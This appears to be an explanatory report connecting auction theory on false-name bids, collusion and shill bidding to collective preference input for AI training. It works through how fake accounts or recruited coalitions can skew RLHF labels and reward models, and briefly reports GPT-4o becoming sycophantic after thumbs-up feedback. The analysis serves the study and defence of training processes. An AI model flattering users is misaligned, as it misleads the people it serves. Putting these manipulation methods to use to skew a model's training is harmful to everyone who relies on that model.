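# False identities and coalitions in collective preference input to AI training

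## How collective preferences enter AI training, and the terms used here

Collective preference input means training an AI model on the ratings, votes or stated values of many people. Developers of large language models rely on it because nobody can write down in full what makes an answer good, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Participants may be paid workers, users, members of the public responding to a consultation, or organisations that each represent a group.

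A process like this turns many reports into one model, which gives participants a reason to seek more than their share of influence. They can take part several times under different names, or agree with other participants on what each will report. Economists studied both problems in auctions long before language models existed, and much of the vocabulary and many of the theorems come from that work. Many of these theorems assume payments, which AI training usually doesn't involve.

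### Three channels

The most familiar channel is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. The developer uses many such picks to build a reward model, a learned function that scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them, and then trains the language model towards high scores. The people who pick, called labelers, may be hired workers or users. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection", and its *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the training material. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service, and added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version flattered people and encouraged their impulses, and OpenAI began withdrawing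 it three days later. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that several changes together had weakened its main reward signal, and that the clicks had probably made things worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Ordinary clicks, with no attack involved, had apparently helped change the behaviour of a widely used product.

Collective preferences can also enter training through written principles. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, a short list of principles replaces human judgments about harm. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026), the model criticises and revises its own answers against the list, and the resulting comparisons train the reward model. A developer can write the list alone or involve the public. In collective constitution projects, people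 propose statements and vote on each other's proposals, and the statements with enough support go into the document. A participant then influences a principle rather than a single comparison, and that principle can affect every comparison the AI makes under it. Participants' influence on the model is also harder to trace. Rawat notes that the preferences in the finished model no longer trace back to a sample of people, only to whatever did the labelling.

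In the third channel the participants are organisations. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the hypothetical example of hospitals in one city, or departments of one company, for which separate models would cost too much. Each gives the provider a reward model and the number of people it represents, and the provider trains one shared model on the combination. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) describes a version for groups that want to keep their data private. A server sends out the shared model's answers, each group scores them locally, and the server merges the scores, but it cannot inspect the data behind them. The groups in the study were countries and demographic categories from opinion surveys, so this is still a research design. The nearest industrial case is a coalition that NVIDIA (2026) announced in March.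 Eight AI companies are to contribute data, evaluations and expertise to the later training of a shared open model, but NVIDIA did not say whether the data would include preference judgments.

### How a reward model works

Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give each answer a score $r$. The probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is then

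$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the probability that A is preferred to B is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), so a score has no meaning on its own.

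To fit a reward model, the developer uses the formula in reverse, searching for the scores that would have made the labelers' picks most probable (maximum likelihood). If 73 of 100 labelers chose A, the best-fitting gap is $\ln(73/27)$, which is again about 1. Real datasets seldom contain a hundred judgments of the same pair. The reward model is therefore usually a language model whose output layer has been replaced with one that produces a single number, and the developer adjusts its parameters on all the pairs at once. This lets the model score answers that nobody has judged, but it also means that labels on one set of prompts can change the scores on another.

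Next comes the training of the language model itself. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers normally subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, because far from the data the reward model's scores are unreliable and the language model can exploit their errors. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$, the ideal result has a simple form, which Rawat gives: the trained model produces answer $y$ with probability proportional to

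$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda},$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting model's probability for that answer. Suppose the starting model writes A and B equally often and $\lambda$ is 0.5. A gap of 1 then becomes odds of $e^{2}$, about 7.4 to 1, and of these two answers the trained model writes A 88% of the time. A 73% majority among labelers has turned into an 88% share of the output, and a weaker penalty would push the share higher still.

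Some developers skip the reward model and fit the language model directly to the comparisons, a technique called direct preference optimization. This technique uses the same formula, and Rawat notes that it still faces the problem of combining different people's preferences.

### Mechanisms, with an auction as the first example

A mechanism is a rule that turns participants' reports into an outcome and, if money is involved, into payments. Sun and colleagues describe the training of a shared model this way, as a training rule plus a payment rule. Ordinary RLHF also fits this definition, with a payment rule that charges participants nothing.

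The standard teaching example is the second-price auction. Ann, Ben and Cara want the same painting, which is worth 10 to Ann, 8 to Ben and 5 to Cara. Each submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid what the painting is worth to them, Ann wins, pays 8 and gains 2. She would still pay 8 if she bid 9, because Ben's bid sets the price, and she would lose the painting if she bid 7. Ben could win only by bidding above 10, and would then pay 10 for something worth 8 to him.

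A mechanism is strategyproof if no single participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. The second-price auction is strategyproof. Researchers use regret to measure how far an approximately strategyproof mechanism falls short. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) defines a participant's regret as the most they could gain by misreporting while everyone else's reports stay fixed. A strategyproof mechanism has zero regret for every participant in every situation.

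Social welfare is the sum (or average) of all participants' true values for an outcome. The sum is 10 if Ann gets the painting and 5 if Cara does. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism picks the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each participant the loss their presence causes the others. Without Ann, the painting would go to Ben, who values it at 8, so Ann pays 8. Ben and Cara pay nothing because their presence doesn't change the outcome. For a single item, VCG is therefore the same as the second-price auction.

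VCG also applies to decisions whose outcome everyone shares. Suppose a developer must choose between a cautious and a blunt style for one shared assistant. Caution is worth 10 to Ann, while bluntness is worth 8 to Ben and 5 to Cara, so bluntness wins by 13 to 10. Without Ben, caution would have won, and Ann and Cara would have had a total value of 10 instead of 5, so Ben pays 5. Cara pays 2, because without her Ann and Ben would have had a total of 10 instead of 8. Ann pays nothing. Ben and Cara are pivotal, meaning that each one's report changes the outcome, and under VCG only pivotal participants pay.

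This report also uses two stronger properties. A mechanism is false-name-proof if no participant can gain by misreporting or by taking part under several identities. The single-item second-price auction has this property. If Ann placed a second bid of 9 under an invented name, she would only raise her own price from 8 to 9. A mechanism is group-strategyproof if no coalition can misreport so that some members gain and none loses. The same auction lacks this property, so protection against false names does not guarantee protection against coalitions. If Ben agrees to bid nothing, Ann pays Cara's 5 instead of 8, and Ben, who would have lost anyway, is no worse off.

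### Three manipulations that are easy to confuse

Take the 100 labelers again, 73 of whom prefer A.

The simplest manipulation is to misreport preferences under a single identity. A labeler who finds B slightly worse might rate it 1 out of 10 instead of an honest 6 to lower its average. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study such participants in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, where each has one identity and wants to influence the final model.

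Using many names is a different act, and a person can do it without lying about their preferences. Suppose one of the 27 people who prefer B opens 30 more accounts and picks B with each. B now has 57 picks out of 130. A's majority shrinks from 73% to 56%, the fitted gap falls from 1 to about 0.25, and with the same penalty as before the trained model writes A 62% of the time instead of 88%. Every extra pick matches the person's real preference, but the picks appear to come from 130 people when there are only 100. Computer security calls the extra accounts Sybil identities, and auction theory calls them false names. When the seller or whoever runs the process invents the extra participant, the usual word is shill.

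Suppose the 30 accounts instead belonged to 30 real people whom someone had recruited from an online forum and told to pick B. These people would form a coalition, which is a group of distinct participants who coordinate their reports (in an auction, a ring). The tally would again be 57 out of 130, and the dataset could look exactly the same. A perfect identity check would remove all 30 reports in the earlier case but none in this one. If 30 people who like B had joined on their own, there would be nothing to remove, since the purpose of asking the public is to collect preferences like theirs.

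The term "Sybil attack" dates from a 2002 paper, *The Sybil Attack*, by John Douceur of Microsoft Research, who credits the name to his colleague Brian Zill. The paper describes such attacks on peer-to-peer networks, in which computers cooperate without a central operator. These networks often keep copies of a file on several machines so that one hostile machine can do little harm, but this protection fails if a single machine poses as all of them.

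Douceur considered two defences that need no central authority. The first requires every identity to prove that it has its own resources, for instance by solving a computational puzzle. An attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest member can still pass as ten members, and unless all the tests happen at once, the attacker can reuse the same resources to create any number of identities. The second lets accepted members vouch for new ones. Once an attacker has enough accepted identities to supply the required vouchers, those identities can admit any number of others. Douceur concluded that without a central authority to certify identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

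AI developers are in a better position than that, because a company that collects feedback can act as the central authority itself. The cost of doing so and the amount participants have to reveal vary widely. A platform that pays its workers has some reason to know who they are, while a company learns much less about people who use a feedback button open to anyone with a free account.

### How preference input differs from an auction

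The most obvious difference from an auction is that labelers don't pay for influence. If money is involved at all, they receive it as wages. In a second-price auction, the payment rule makes honest bidding the best strategy, and a bidder who wins under a false name still has to pay. Payments that reward honest opinions do exist in theory. Rawat points to Bayesian truth serum, a 2004 scheme for eliciting subjective judgments that nobody can check directly. But charging people for changing the result would be an odd way to consult the public.

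All users also get the same trained model, including those whose preferences lost, whereas a painting at auction goes to only one bidder. This makes preference input closer to an election than to a sale. An and Du treat RLHF as an implicit vote whose counting rule is hidden in the training formula. Any influence one participant gains is over the model that all the others receive.

An auctioneer doesn't need to know what a painting is worth to Ann, because Ann bears the cost of a false bid. When false reports carry no such cost, a developer would like to check the reports themselves, but often has nothing to check them against. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that preference data are judgments made under instructions, time pressure and cultural context, and that two reasonable labelers may disagree. How much this matters depends on the labelers' role. *Three Models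 of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes labelers who apply the developer's own standards, labelers who supply evidence, and labelers who have authority to decide as representatives of the public. A developer can test the first kind against its own answers, and can reasonably check for agreement between labelers when the evidence concerns a fact. Neither test suits people who report the public's preferences or decide on its behalf, because honest members of a divided public will disagree. Checking for agreement is also a poor way to detect Sybil identities, because one person can make thirty accounts agree perfectly.

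Finally, nobody knows the outcome until after training. Unlike Ann, who can look at the painting before she bids, a labeler who picks B cannot tell how the pick will affect answers on other topics, or how much weight the developer will give it beside other signals. That makes precise manipulation harder to plan, but it also makes damage harder to foresee. OpenAI's tests before the GPT-4o release looked good on the whole, and the company recognised the problem only after launch. An and Du, following earlier work by Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig, add that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while in RLHF the possible answers are practically endless and the model changes as the data come in. They therefore treat the classical impossibility theorems about voting as suggestive for RLHF, but don't assume the theorems apply directly.

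## One bidder under several names: false-name bidding

In the auction of a single painting, a second bid under an invented name could only raise Ann's own price. When an auctioneer sells several goods together, a bidder may be able to gain from a false name. In a combinatorial auction, people can bid on packages as well as on single goods. This is useful when goods are complements, meaning that a bidder values the package at more than the sum of its parts. A mobile operator, for instance, may need licences for several neighbouring regions before it has a viable business. Goods are substitutes if a bidder needs the second one less after getting the first.

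VCG works well with packages as long as each bidder has one identity. In the late 1990s, Makoto Yokoo, Yuko Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara, researchers at the Japanese telecommunications company NTT, showed that it can fail when a bidder has two identities. On the internet, a second identity may require only a new email address.

### Eight dollars under one name, five under two

Yokoo (2010), in *False-name-Proof Combinatorial Auction Mechanisms*, gives an example with two goods, a and b, and two bidders. With names added, their values in dollars are:

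| | a alone | b alone | both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 8 |

If both bid honestly, Ann gets both goods because she values them at 11 and Ben values them at 8. She pays 8, the value Ben would have got if she hadn't bid, and gains 3.

Now Ann enters a second time as "Dora". Under her own name she bids 6 for a and shows no interest in b. As Dora she bids 5 for b and shows no interest in a. The auctioneer sees three bidders, and the best division gives a to Ann and b to Dora, for a total of 11. VCG then sets two prices:

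- Without Ann, Ben would get both goods and the others' total would be 8. With her, Dora has b, worth 5, and Ben has nothing. Ann's presence costs the others 8 − 5 = 3, so she pays 3.
- Without Dora, the others' total would again be 8. With her, Ann has a, worth 6. Dora pays 8 − 6 = 2.

Ann gets both goods for 5 dollars instead of 8, and gains 6 instead of 3. The two bids state her true values, 6 for a and 5 for b. But VCG treats Dora as a separate participant, so the auctioneer subtracts Dora's 5 from Ben's loss when calculating Ann's price, and subtracts Ann's 6 from it when calculating Dora's.

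Ann can gain from a second name because Ben has no use for one good without the other. Her own preferences don't create the opportunity, since her values simply add up. Suppose instead that Ben valued each good at 4 and the pair at 8. Without Ann's bid, he would take a and leave b to Dora, so the others' total would be 9 instead of 5 and Ann would pay 4. Dora would also pay 4, so Ann would pay 8 in total under the two names, exactly what she pays under one.

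### When VCG is safe

Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, found a general condition under which splitting never pays. Let $U(Y)$ be the surplus of a set of bidders $Y$, meaning the highest total value they could reach by dividing all the goods among themselves. Suppose someone bids under two names, 1 and 2, against rivals $Y$. Compared with a single bid that combines the two, the saving is

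$$U(Y\cup\{1,2\})+U(Y)-U(Y\cup\{1\})-U(Y\cup\{2\}).$$

In the example, with Ben as the only rival, this is 11 + 8 − 8 − 8 = 3, the difference between paying 8 and paying 5.

The surplus function is concave over bidders if a newcomer never adds more surplus to a group than to a smaller group within it. In that case the expression above cannot be positive, so bidding under two names never saves money. Using more than two names doesn't save money either, because the bidder could merge them two at a time without paying more. The example breaks the condition because Dora adds nothing to Ben alone, whose surplus is 8 with or without her, but adds 3 to Ben and Ann together.

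Concavity holds when the goods are what economists call gross substitutes for every bidder, meaning that if the prices of some goods rise, a bidder still wants the goods it wanted before whose prices stayed the same. For example, identical units meet this condition if each additional unit is worth no more to a bidder than the one before.

The theorem also requires the submitted bids, not only the true values, to come from the safe class. If every bidder wants only the complete pair, the surplus is the highest single value and concavity holds. But concavity fails once one of them submits bids under two names, each for one good.

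False-name bidding resembles collusion with partners who have no interest of their own in the goods, and Yokoo describes it as a restricted form of collusion. But a rule that protects against coalitions doesn't necessarily protect against false names, just as protection against false names didn't prevent collusion in the painting example. Yokoo and colleagues give the example of a seller who fixes a price and draws the buyer at random from everyone willing to pay more than that. No coalition can gain by misreporting, but a person who enters under five names has five chances in the draw.

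### Why no efficient auction is safe

Yokoo and colleagues proved that no change to VCG's payment rule can make it false-name-proof while keeping it Pareto efficient, which here means that the goods always go where their total value is highest. The proof assumes that some rule has both properties and derives a contradiction from three situations.

In the first, Ann wants only a and values it at 7, Cara wants only b and values it at 7, and Ben wants only the pair and values it at 12. Efficiency requires Ann and Cara to win, since 14 is more than 12. If Ann valued a at only 5.01, she would still have to win, because 5.01 + 7 is more than 12. She would pay at most 5.01, since otherwise she would do better to stay away. So when she values a at 7, she must also pay at most 5.01, or she would report 5.01 instead. The same goes for Cara, so together they pay at most 10.02.

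Next, suppose Cara is absent and Ann values each good at 7 and the pair at 14. She should win both. Her price can't exceed 10.02, because otherwise she could pay less by splitting into two names and recreating the first situation.

Finally, suppose Ann values each good at only 5.5, and the pair at 11. Ben, with his 12, should now win. But Ann can report 7 for each good, as in the second situation, and get the pair for at most 10.02. She gains at least 0.98 by exaggerating, so the rule wasn't even strategyproof.

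The argument doesn't depend on how the rule computes its payments, so it covers every auction of this kind. A designer who can't verify identities has to give up either guaranteed efficiency or the assurance that honest bidding under one name is always best.

### How a bidder would choose the false bids

Ann can pay less than five dollars. Sher (2008), in *Optimal Shill Bidding in the VCG Mechanism*, works out the best use of false names for a bidder who knows what the rivals have bid. Sher's "shills" are the bidder's own extra identities and have nothing to do with the seller. The bidder finds the cheapest way to win each possible package, then chooses the package with the largest difference between value and price.

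For the cheapest way, treat all the rivals as one, and let $v_b(S)$ be the most value they could get from a set of goods $S$. Suppose Ann wants the package $B$ out of all goods $N$. She divides $B$ into parts and gives each part $P$ to a separate name, which bids a large amount for that part and nothing else. Her total payment is

$$\sum_{P}\left[v_b\big((N\setminus B)\cup P\big)-v_b(N\setminus B)\right].$$

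Each name pays only what its goods would be worth to the rivals if they got them in addition to the goods Ann leaves them. She divides her goods among the names so that the total payment is as small as possible. Her bids have to be high enough that each name wins, and would still win if any one of her other names dropped out.

In the two-good example, she leaves Ben nothing, and neither good alone is worth anything to him, so both terms are zero. If Ann and Dora each bid 9 for one good, each pays nothing. Without Ann, Dora's 9 would still beat Ben's 8, and the same holds for Ann's bid without Dora. Neither name is pivotal because removing just one would not change Ben's outcome, although together they keep him from winning.

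The best number of names depends on the rivals' combined preferences. If the goods are substitutes under those preferences, one name is best. If they are pure complements, one name per good is best. In mixed cases, the best number can fall in between. In one of Sher's examples with three goods, winning all of them costs 6 under one name, 7 under three, and 5 under two, with one name bidding for a pair and the other for the remaining good.

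With many goods, finding the best division is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This gives the auctioneer only limited protection, because determining the winners of a combinatorial auction is also NP-hard.

Uncertainty probably protects the auctioneer more. Ann wouldn't normally know Ben's bid, and Sher presents the analysis as a worst case. If two more people had each bid 8 for one of the goods, Ann's two bids of 9 would have won both goods for 16, which is 5 more than they are worth to her. Honest bidders never risk paying more than the goods are worth to them. Sher proves that when false names are possible, a bidder in VCG has no dominant strategy, meaning one that does at least as well as every alternative whatever the rivals do. False names sometimes do better than honest bidding, but no plan for using them always does at least as well.

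### Auctions in which extra names are useless

A designer who wants a firm guarantee can start from a form that Yokoo (2003), in *Characterization of Strategy/False-Name Proof Combinatorial Auction Protocols*, calls price-oriented and rationing-free. Each bidder faces a price for every package, computed only from the other bidders' reports, and receives the package best for them at those prices. Because bidders' reports don't affect their own prices, they can't gain by lying under a single name. "Rationing-free" means that bidders always get what they would choose, so the designer must set prices at which no two bidders choose the same good. The second-price auction has this form, and its price is the highest rival bid.

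Protection against false names requires one further condition, set out in *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (Guo and Conitzer, 2012). Any group of winners must together pay at least the price that one bidder would face for all their goods if the group were absent. Put loosely, a package may not cost more than its parts bought separately. VCG breaks this condition in the two-good example, where Ann and Dora together pay 5, but a single buyer facing only Ben would pay 8.

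The simplest auction that satisfies the condition is a second-price auction that sells everything as one lot, which leaves a bidder nothing to split among several names. However, this auction is wasteful whenever different people want different things.

The Leveled Division Set protocol is a more flexible alternative, introduced by the same team at NTT. It uses reserve prices, below which the auctioneer will not sell, to decide whether to sell goods together or apart. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol against False-name Bids*, illustrate it with two goods, A and B, each with a reserve price of 50. What happens depends on how many bidders value the pair at 100 or more:

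- If two or more do, the auctioneer sells the pair as one lot at the second-highest bid.
- If nobody does, the auctioneer sells the goods separately, for at least 50 each.
- If exactly one bidder does, that bidder gets the better of two deals: the pair for 100, or whatever they would have won in a separate sale. Nobody else gets anything.

Someone who buys the two goods under two names therefore pays at least 100. But the auctioneer sells the goods separately only when no rival values the pair at 100 or more, and in that case the buyer could have bought both under one name for exactly 100.

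In one example of this waste, one bidder values A at 80 and the pair at 110, and another values B at 80 and the pair at 105. Giving A to the first bidder and B to the second would produce the highest total value, 160. The protocol instead sells the pair to the first bidder for 105, and the total value is 110.

If the second bidder instead values the pair at only 80, and a third bidder would pay 60 for A, the first bidder gets A for 60. B goes unsold, even though the second bidder values it at 80 and would pay the reserve price. The auctioneer can't let the second bidder have B, because then the second bidder in the earlier case could get B by understating the value of the pair.

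Simulations with two goods and ten bidders indicate the average loss. When each bidder had a 50% chance of seeing the goods as substitutes, the efficient total averaged 1.79, against 1.66 for the single lot. At 70%, the averages were 1.78 and 1.50. The new protocol did better than the single lot when reserve prices were well chosen, but reserves that are too high can leave goods unsold. With more goods, the auctioneer must also decide in advance which packages to offer at which stage. Yokoo (2001), in *Bundle Design in Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids*, calls this a very complicated optimisation problem, though a heuristic came close to the best possible total in simulation.

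False-name-proofness is also easy to get wrong. *Characterizing False-name-proof Allocation Rules in Combinatorial Auctions* (Todo, Iwasaki and colleagues, 2009) introduced a test that depends only on who wins which goods. In the paper, two existing auctions that researchers had believed to be false-name-proof failed the test.

These results assume that a bidder pays for whatever each false name wins. Guo and Conitzer consider a bidder who can abandon a name after the auction instead of paying. In their example, one rival bids 4 for goods A and B together, and another bids 2 for B. A third person values A at 1 and doesn't want B. Under VCG, this person can't gain from false names if they have to pay under all of them. But if they can abandon a name, they gain by bidding 1 for A under one name and 4 for B under another. Both bids win, the price of A is zero, and the person abandons the second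 name without paying for B. The single-lot auction also prevents this strategy, but the Leveled Division Set protocol doesn't.

### What the protection costs, and whether it is worth it

Averages from small simulations are a poor guide to the worst case, which Iwasaki, Conitzer and colleagues (2010) studied in *Worst-case efficiency ratio in false-name-proof combinatorial auction mechanisms*. They proved that with $m$ goods, no false-name-proof auction can guarantee more than $2/(m+1)$ of the efficient total. The result covers auctions that don't use chance, treat all goods alike, and meet a mild technical condition about adding a good only one bidder wants.

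In an auction of three goods, suppose one bidder offers 10 for all of them together, while three others each want a single good and offer just under 10, just under 5 and just under 5. Serving these three would produce a total value of almost 20. But if a rule let them win, a lone bidder could exploit it by inventing the other two. A false-name-proof auction that guarantees any share of the best possible value must therefore give everything to the first bidder. That produces 10, about half of the best possible value, and with nine goods the share falls to a fifth. Existing auctions generally do worse. With $m$ goods, selling them all as a single lot guarantees a share of $1/m$, and the Leveled Division Set protocol guarantees nothing.

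Alkalay-Houlihan and Vetta (2014), in *False-Name Bidding and Economic Efficiency in Combinatorial Auctions*, reply that preventing false-name bids may do more harm than the bids themselves. Honest bids are only a means of getting goods to the people who value them most, so they ask how much value VCG loses when people cheat. Their answer depends on how strongly the goods complement each other. Suppose a good never adds more than $\alpha$ times as much value to a package as it adds to a smaller package within it. Then at any Nash equilibrium, where no bidder can gain by changing strategy alone, VCG achieves at least $1/(1+\alpha)$ of the maximum total value, however many goods there are.

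They proved this for two cases. In the first, any number of bidders may use false names, but none of them bids in a way that could lose money, and all bids, including false ones, respect the same limit $\alpha$. In the second, only one bidder uses false names, and that bidder may bid anything.

In their example, two bidders compete for two broadband licences. Dodgers values either licence at 1 billion dollars and the pair at 8 billion. Horizon values one licence at 4 billion and gains nothing from a second. Dodgers should win both, but Horizon enters under two names, bids 8 billion for one licence with each, and gets both for 1 billion apiece. Ann's trick cost only the seller, but this one also gives the licences to the wrong bidder, which halves their total value from 8 billion to 4 billion. For Dodgers, the first licence adds 1 billion and the second adds 7 billion, so $\alpha$ is 7 and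 the theorem guarantees only an eighth of the highest possible total value.

The guarantee is more useful when complements are weaker. If $\alpha$ is 2, VCG keeps at least a third of the efficient total. The false-name-proof auctions known to Alkalay-Houlihan and Vetta can fall to $1/m$ of that total, or a tenth with ten goods, even when the goods are not complements. For a large sale with mild complements, their case for VCG is the stronger one.

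The theorem's guarantee weakens in other settings. Ben's preferences in the two-good example have no finite $\alpha$, because a good that is worth nothing to him alone adds 8 to the value of the other, so the theorem guarantees nothing there. It also doesn't cover revenue, and Ann's tricks cut the seller's income from 8 to 5 or to zero. Alkalay-Houlihan and Vetta can set revenue aside for government auctions, where efficiency is usually the stated aim. The theorem also assumes that bidders reach an equilibrium, which is harder to defend. With no dominant strategy, they must guess what the others will do, and Yokoo and colleagues had already argued that this makes the outcome very hard to predict.

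The guarantee is also about goods that an auctioneer divides among bidders, but everyone shares the same AI model. In the earlier choice between a cautious and a blunt assistant, caution is worth 10 to Ann, and bluntness is worth 8 to Ben and 5 to Cara. Under one name, Ann would have to report more than 13 for caution to win, and VCG would charge her 13 for something worth 10 to her. If she uses two names that each report 14, caution wins by 28 to 13. Caution would still win by 14 to 13 if either name were removed, so neither name is pivotal and Ann pays nothing. She could do the same if caution were worth only 1 to her, and the total value would then be 1 instead of 13. Ben and Cara can respond by inventing names of their own, but then the side that reports the higher total wins, and with enough names it pays nothing.

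## Fake bids placed by the seller: shill bidding

A seller can also bid under a false name to make a buyer pay more, which is called shill bidding. In the earlier second-price auction, Ann pays Ben's bid of 8 for a painting worth 10 to her. If the seller also bids 9.50 under an invented name, Ann pays 9.50 instead. The risk for the seller is bidding too high. With a fake bid of 10.50, the seller would have outbid Ann, kept the painting and earned nothing.

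A seller may also openly set a reserve price of 9.50 and refuse to sell for less. Komo, Kominers and Roughgarden (2024), in *Shill-Proof Auctions*, argue that what a shill bid adds to a reserve price depends on when the seller can act and what the seller knows by then. A seller who announces a reserve price in advance has to guess what people will pay, whereas one who submits a shill bid after reading the sealed bids already knows what they offered.

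### Rising and falling prices

In an English auction the price rises until only one bidder is left. Suppose the seller thinks each bidder's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. Ben drops out at 8, so the seller knows only that Ann's value is between 8 and 12. The seller can sell to Ann now for 8. Pushing the price to 9 with a shill bid would lose the sale a quarter of the time and bring in 6.75 on average, and pushing it further would bring in even less.

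This works only if the auction opened at the right reserve price, which is 6 for these beliefs. If bidding had opened at zero and only one bidder remained at a price of 2, pushing the price to 6 would succeed 60% of the time and bring in 3.60 on average.

Komo and colleagues call an auction weakly shill-proof if, in equilibrium, a seller who knows only what the bidding has revealed can't expect to gain from shill bids. It is strongly shill-proof if the seller couldn't gain from them even if she knew every bidder's exact value. The English auction with the right reserve price is weakly but not strongly shill-proof, because a seller who knew Ann's value would bid her up to 9.99.

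In a Dutch auction, the price starts high and falls until somebody takes the item. A shill bid ends the sale, so the seller keeps the painting and earns nothing. Knowing Ann's value doesn't help the seller, since no fake bid can raise the price she pays.

The main theorem is that the Dutch auction, with the right reserve price, is the only strongly shill-proof format among public auctions that maximise the seller's expected revenue. In every other such format, a bidder can at some point show interest without ending the sale. A shill can do this to raise the effective reserve or make competition look stronger, which leads real bidders to offer more.

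The November 2024 version of the paper assumes a single item and bidders whose private values are drawn independently from one known distribution. That distribution must be regular, a technical condition under which a seller who starts with the best reserve wouldn't want to raise it as bidding proceeds. "Public" means every bidder sees every earlier move, and the uniqueness result depends on this. In a sealed first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid, a fake bid that nobody sees can't change anyone's payment.

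Protection against the seller makes bidding harder for Ann. If she takes the painting at 10 she gains nothing, and if she waits for 8.50 she gains 1.50, provided nobody else takes it first. She has to guess her rivals' values, so the Dutch auction isn't strategyproof. The standard formats, each with the right reserve, compare as follows:

| Auction | Each bidder acts only once | Strategyproof for buyers | Weakly shill-proof |
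|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price, sealed | yes | yes | no |
| First-price, sealed | yes | no | yes |
| English | no | yes | yes |
| Dutch | no | no | yes (also strongly) |

No row has three plain yeses, and Komo and colleagues proved that no revenue-maximising auction can. Suppose each bidder acts once, and consider any bidder except the last. If this bidder's price depended on later bids, a seller who controlled the later bidders would choose the bids that raised it most. In a weakly shill-proof auction, then, the price can depend only on earlier bids and the bidder's own. If honest bidding is to be best, the price can't depend on the bidder's own bid either. The price is therefore settled before the bidder acts, and anyone who would gain at that price should bid as high as possible to be sure of winning. As a result, the auctioneer can no longer tell who values the item most. The result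 holds without the regularity assumption.

For some distributions of bidders' values, the auctioneer can stop an English auction early, finish with a sealed second-price round, and still have a strategyproof and weakly shill-proof auction. An auctioneer who wants the item to go to whoever values it most, however low that value is, can't rely on a reserve price. Komo and colleagues point to fish auctions in Honolulu and Sydney, which open at an intermediate price that rises if anyone bids and falls if nobody does. They prove that a public auction that always sells to the bidder with the highest value must work like a Dutch auction below the best reserve price to be weakly shill-proof without fine-tuning to bidders' values.

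### How common shill bidding is

Komo and colleagues cite an estimate that nearly 10% of bidders on eBay Motors were shills. *How Serious is Shill Bidding in Online Auctions?* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2020), the source of that figure, studied listings of used Toyotas from June 2008 to March 2009. It estimates that around 9% of bidders were shills and that 22% of listings had shill bids.

The estimate is rough because Chen and colleagues inferred shilling from behaviour, such as bidding only in one seller's auctions, and had no confirmed cases. Most usernames showed only their first and last characters, so the researchers also had to work out which bids came from the same person. When they tested their method for doing this on bidders with fully visible usernames, it identified 81% correctly.

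Sellers who used shills seem to have set a low starting price to attract interest and then bid against their own customers. Their starting prices were lower than those of other listings by 8% of the car's standard guide value, and their final prices were higher by 5.5% of that value. But Chen and colleagues describe experiments in which bidders who knew that sellers could use shills bid so cautiously that sellers earned less than when shilling was impossible.

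### Lying about real bidders

An auctioneer can get the same 9.50 out of Ann without inventing a bidder, by telling her that somebody bid 9.50. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) studies this kind of cheating in a model where the auctioneer speaks to each bidder privately. A lie is safe if everything each bidder sees could also have happened in an honest auction. Ann bid 10, so a price of 9.50 looks normal to her, but a price of 11 would not. An auction is credible if the auctioneer can't do better with a safe lie than by following the rules.

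The second-price auction fails this test. Akbarpour and Li quote a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted charging a trusting elderly customer the full amount of his postal bids, even when the next bid was much lower. The first-price auction passes because Ann knows what she bid and can check that she paid exactly that. The English auction passes because Ann may drop out if the auctioneer invents rival bids. Under assumptions close to those of Komo and colleagues, the first-price auction is the only credible revenue-maximising format with a single sealed round, and the English auction is the only credible revenue-maximising format that is also strategyproof. Komo and colleagues show that, among revenue-maximising auctions, every strongly shill-proof one is credible and every credible one is weakly shill-proof.

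Even the first-price auction loses its protection if the seller has a private cost, a minimum acceptable price that bidders don't know. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) shows that such a seller can profit by quietly lowering the reserve for the last bidder, who can't tell this seller from an honest one with a lower cost.

An auctioneer can also gain by discarding real bids. Suppose Ann wants only good a and Cara wants only good b, each valuing hers at 9, while Ben would pay 8 for the pair. Under VCG, Ann and Cara win and pay nothing, because either one alone would outbid Ben. If the auctioneer discards Cara's bid, Ann has to pay 8. Rastegari, Condon and Leyton-Brown (2010), in *Revenue monotonicity in deterministic, dominant-strategy combinatorial auctions*, proved that dropping a bidder can raise revenue under a broad class of strategyproof auctions, not only VCG.

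### When the organiser of a preference process cheats

In AI training, whoever runs the process is in the auctioneer's position. This may be the developer, a vendor that supplies labels, or a platform that hosts a vote. The theorems above are about selling goods, so they apply here only by analogy.

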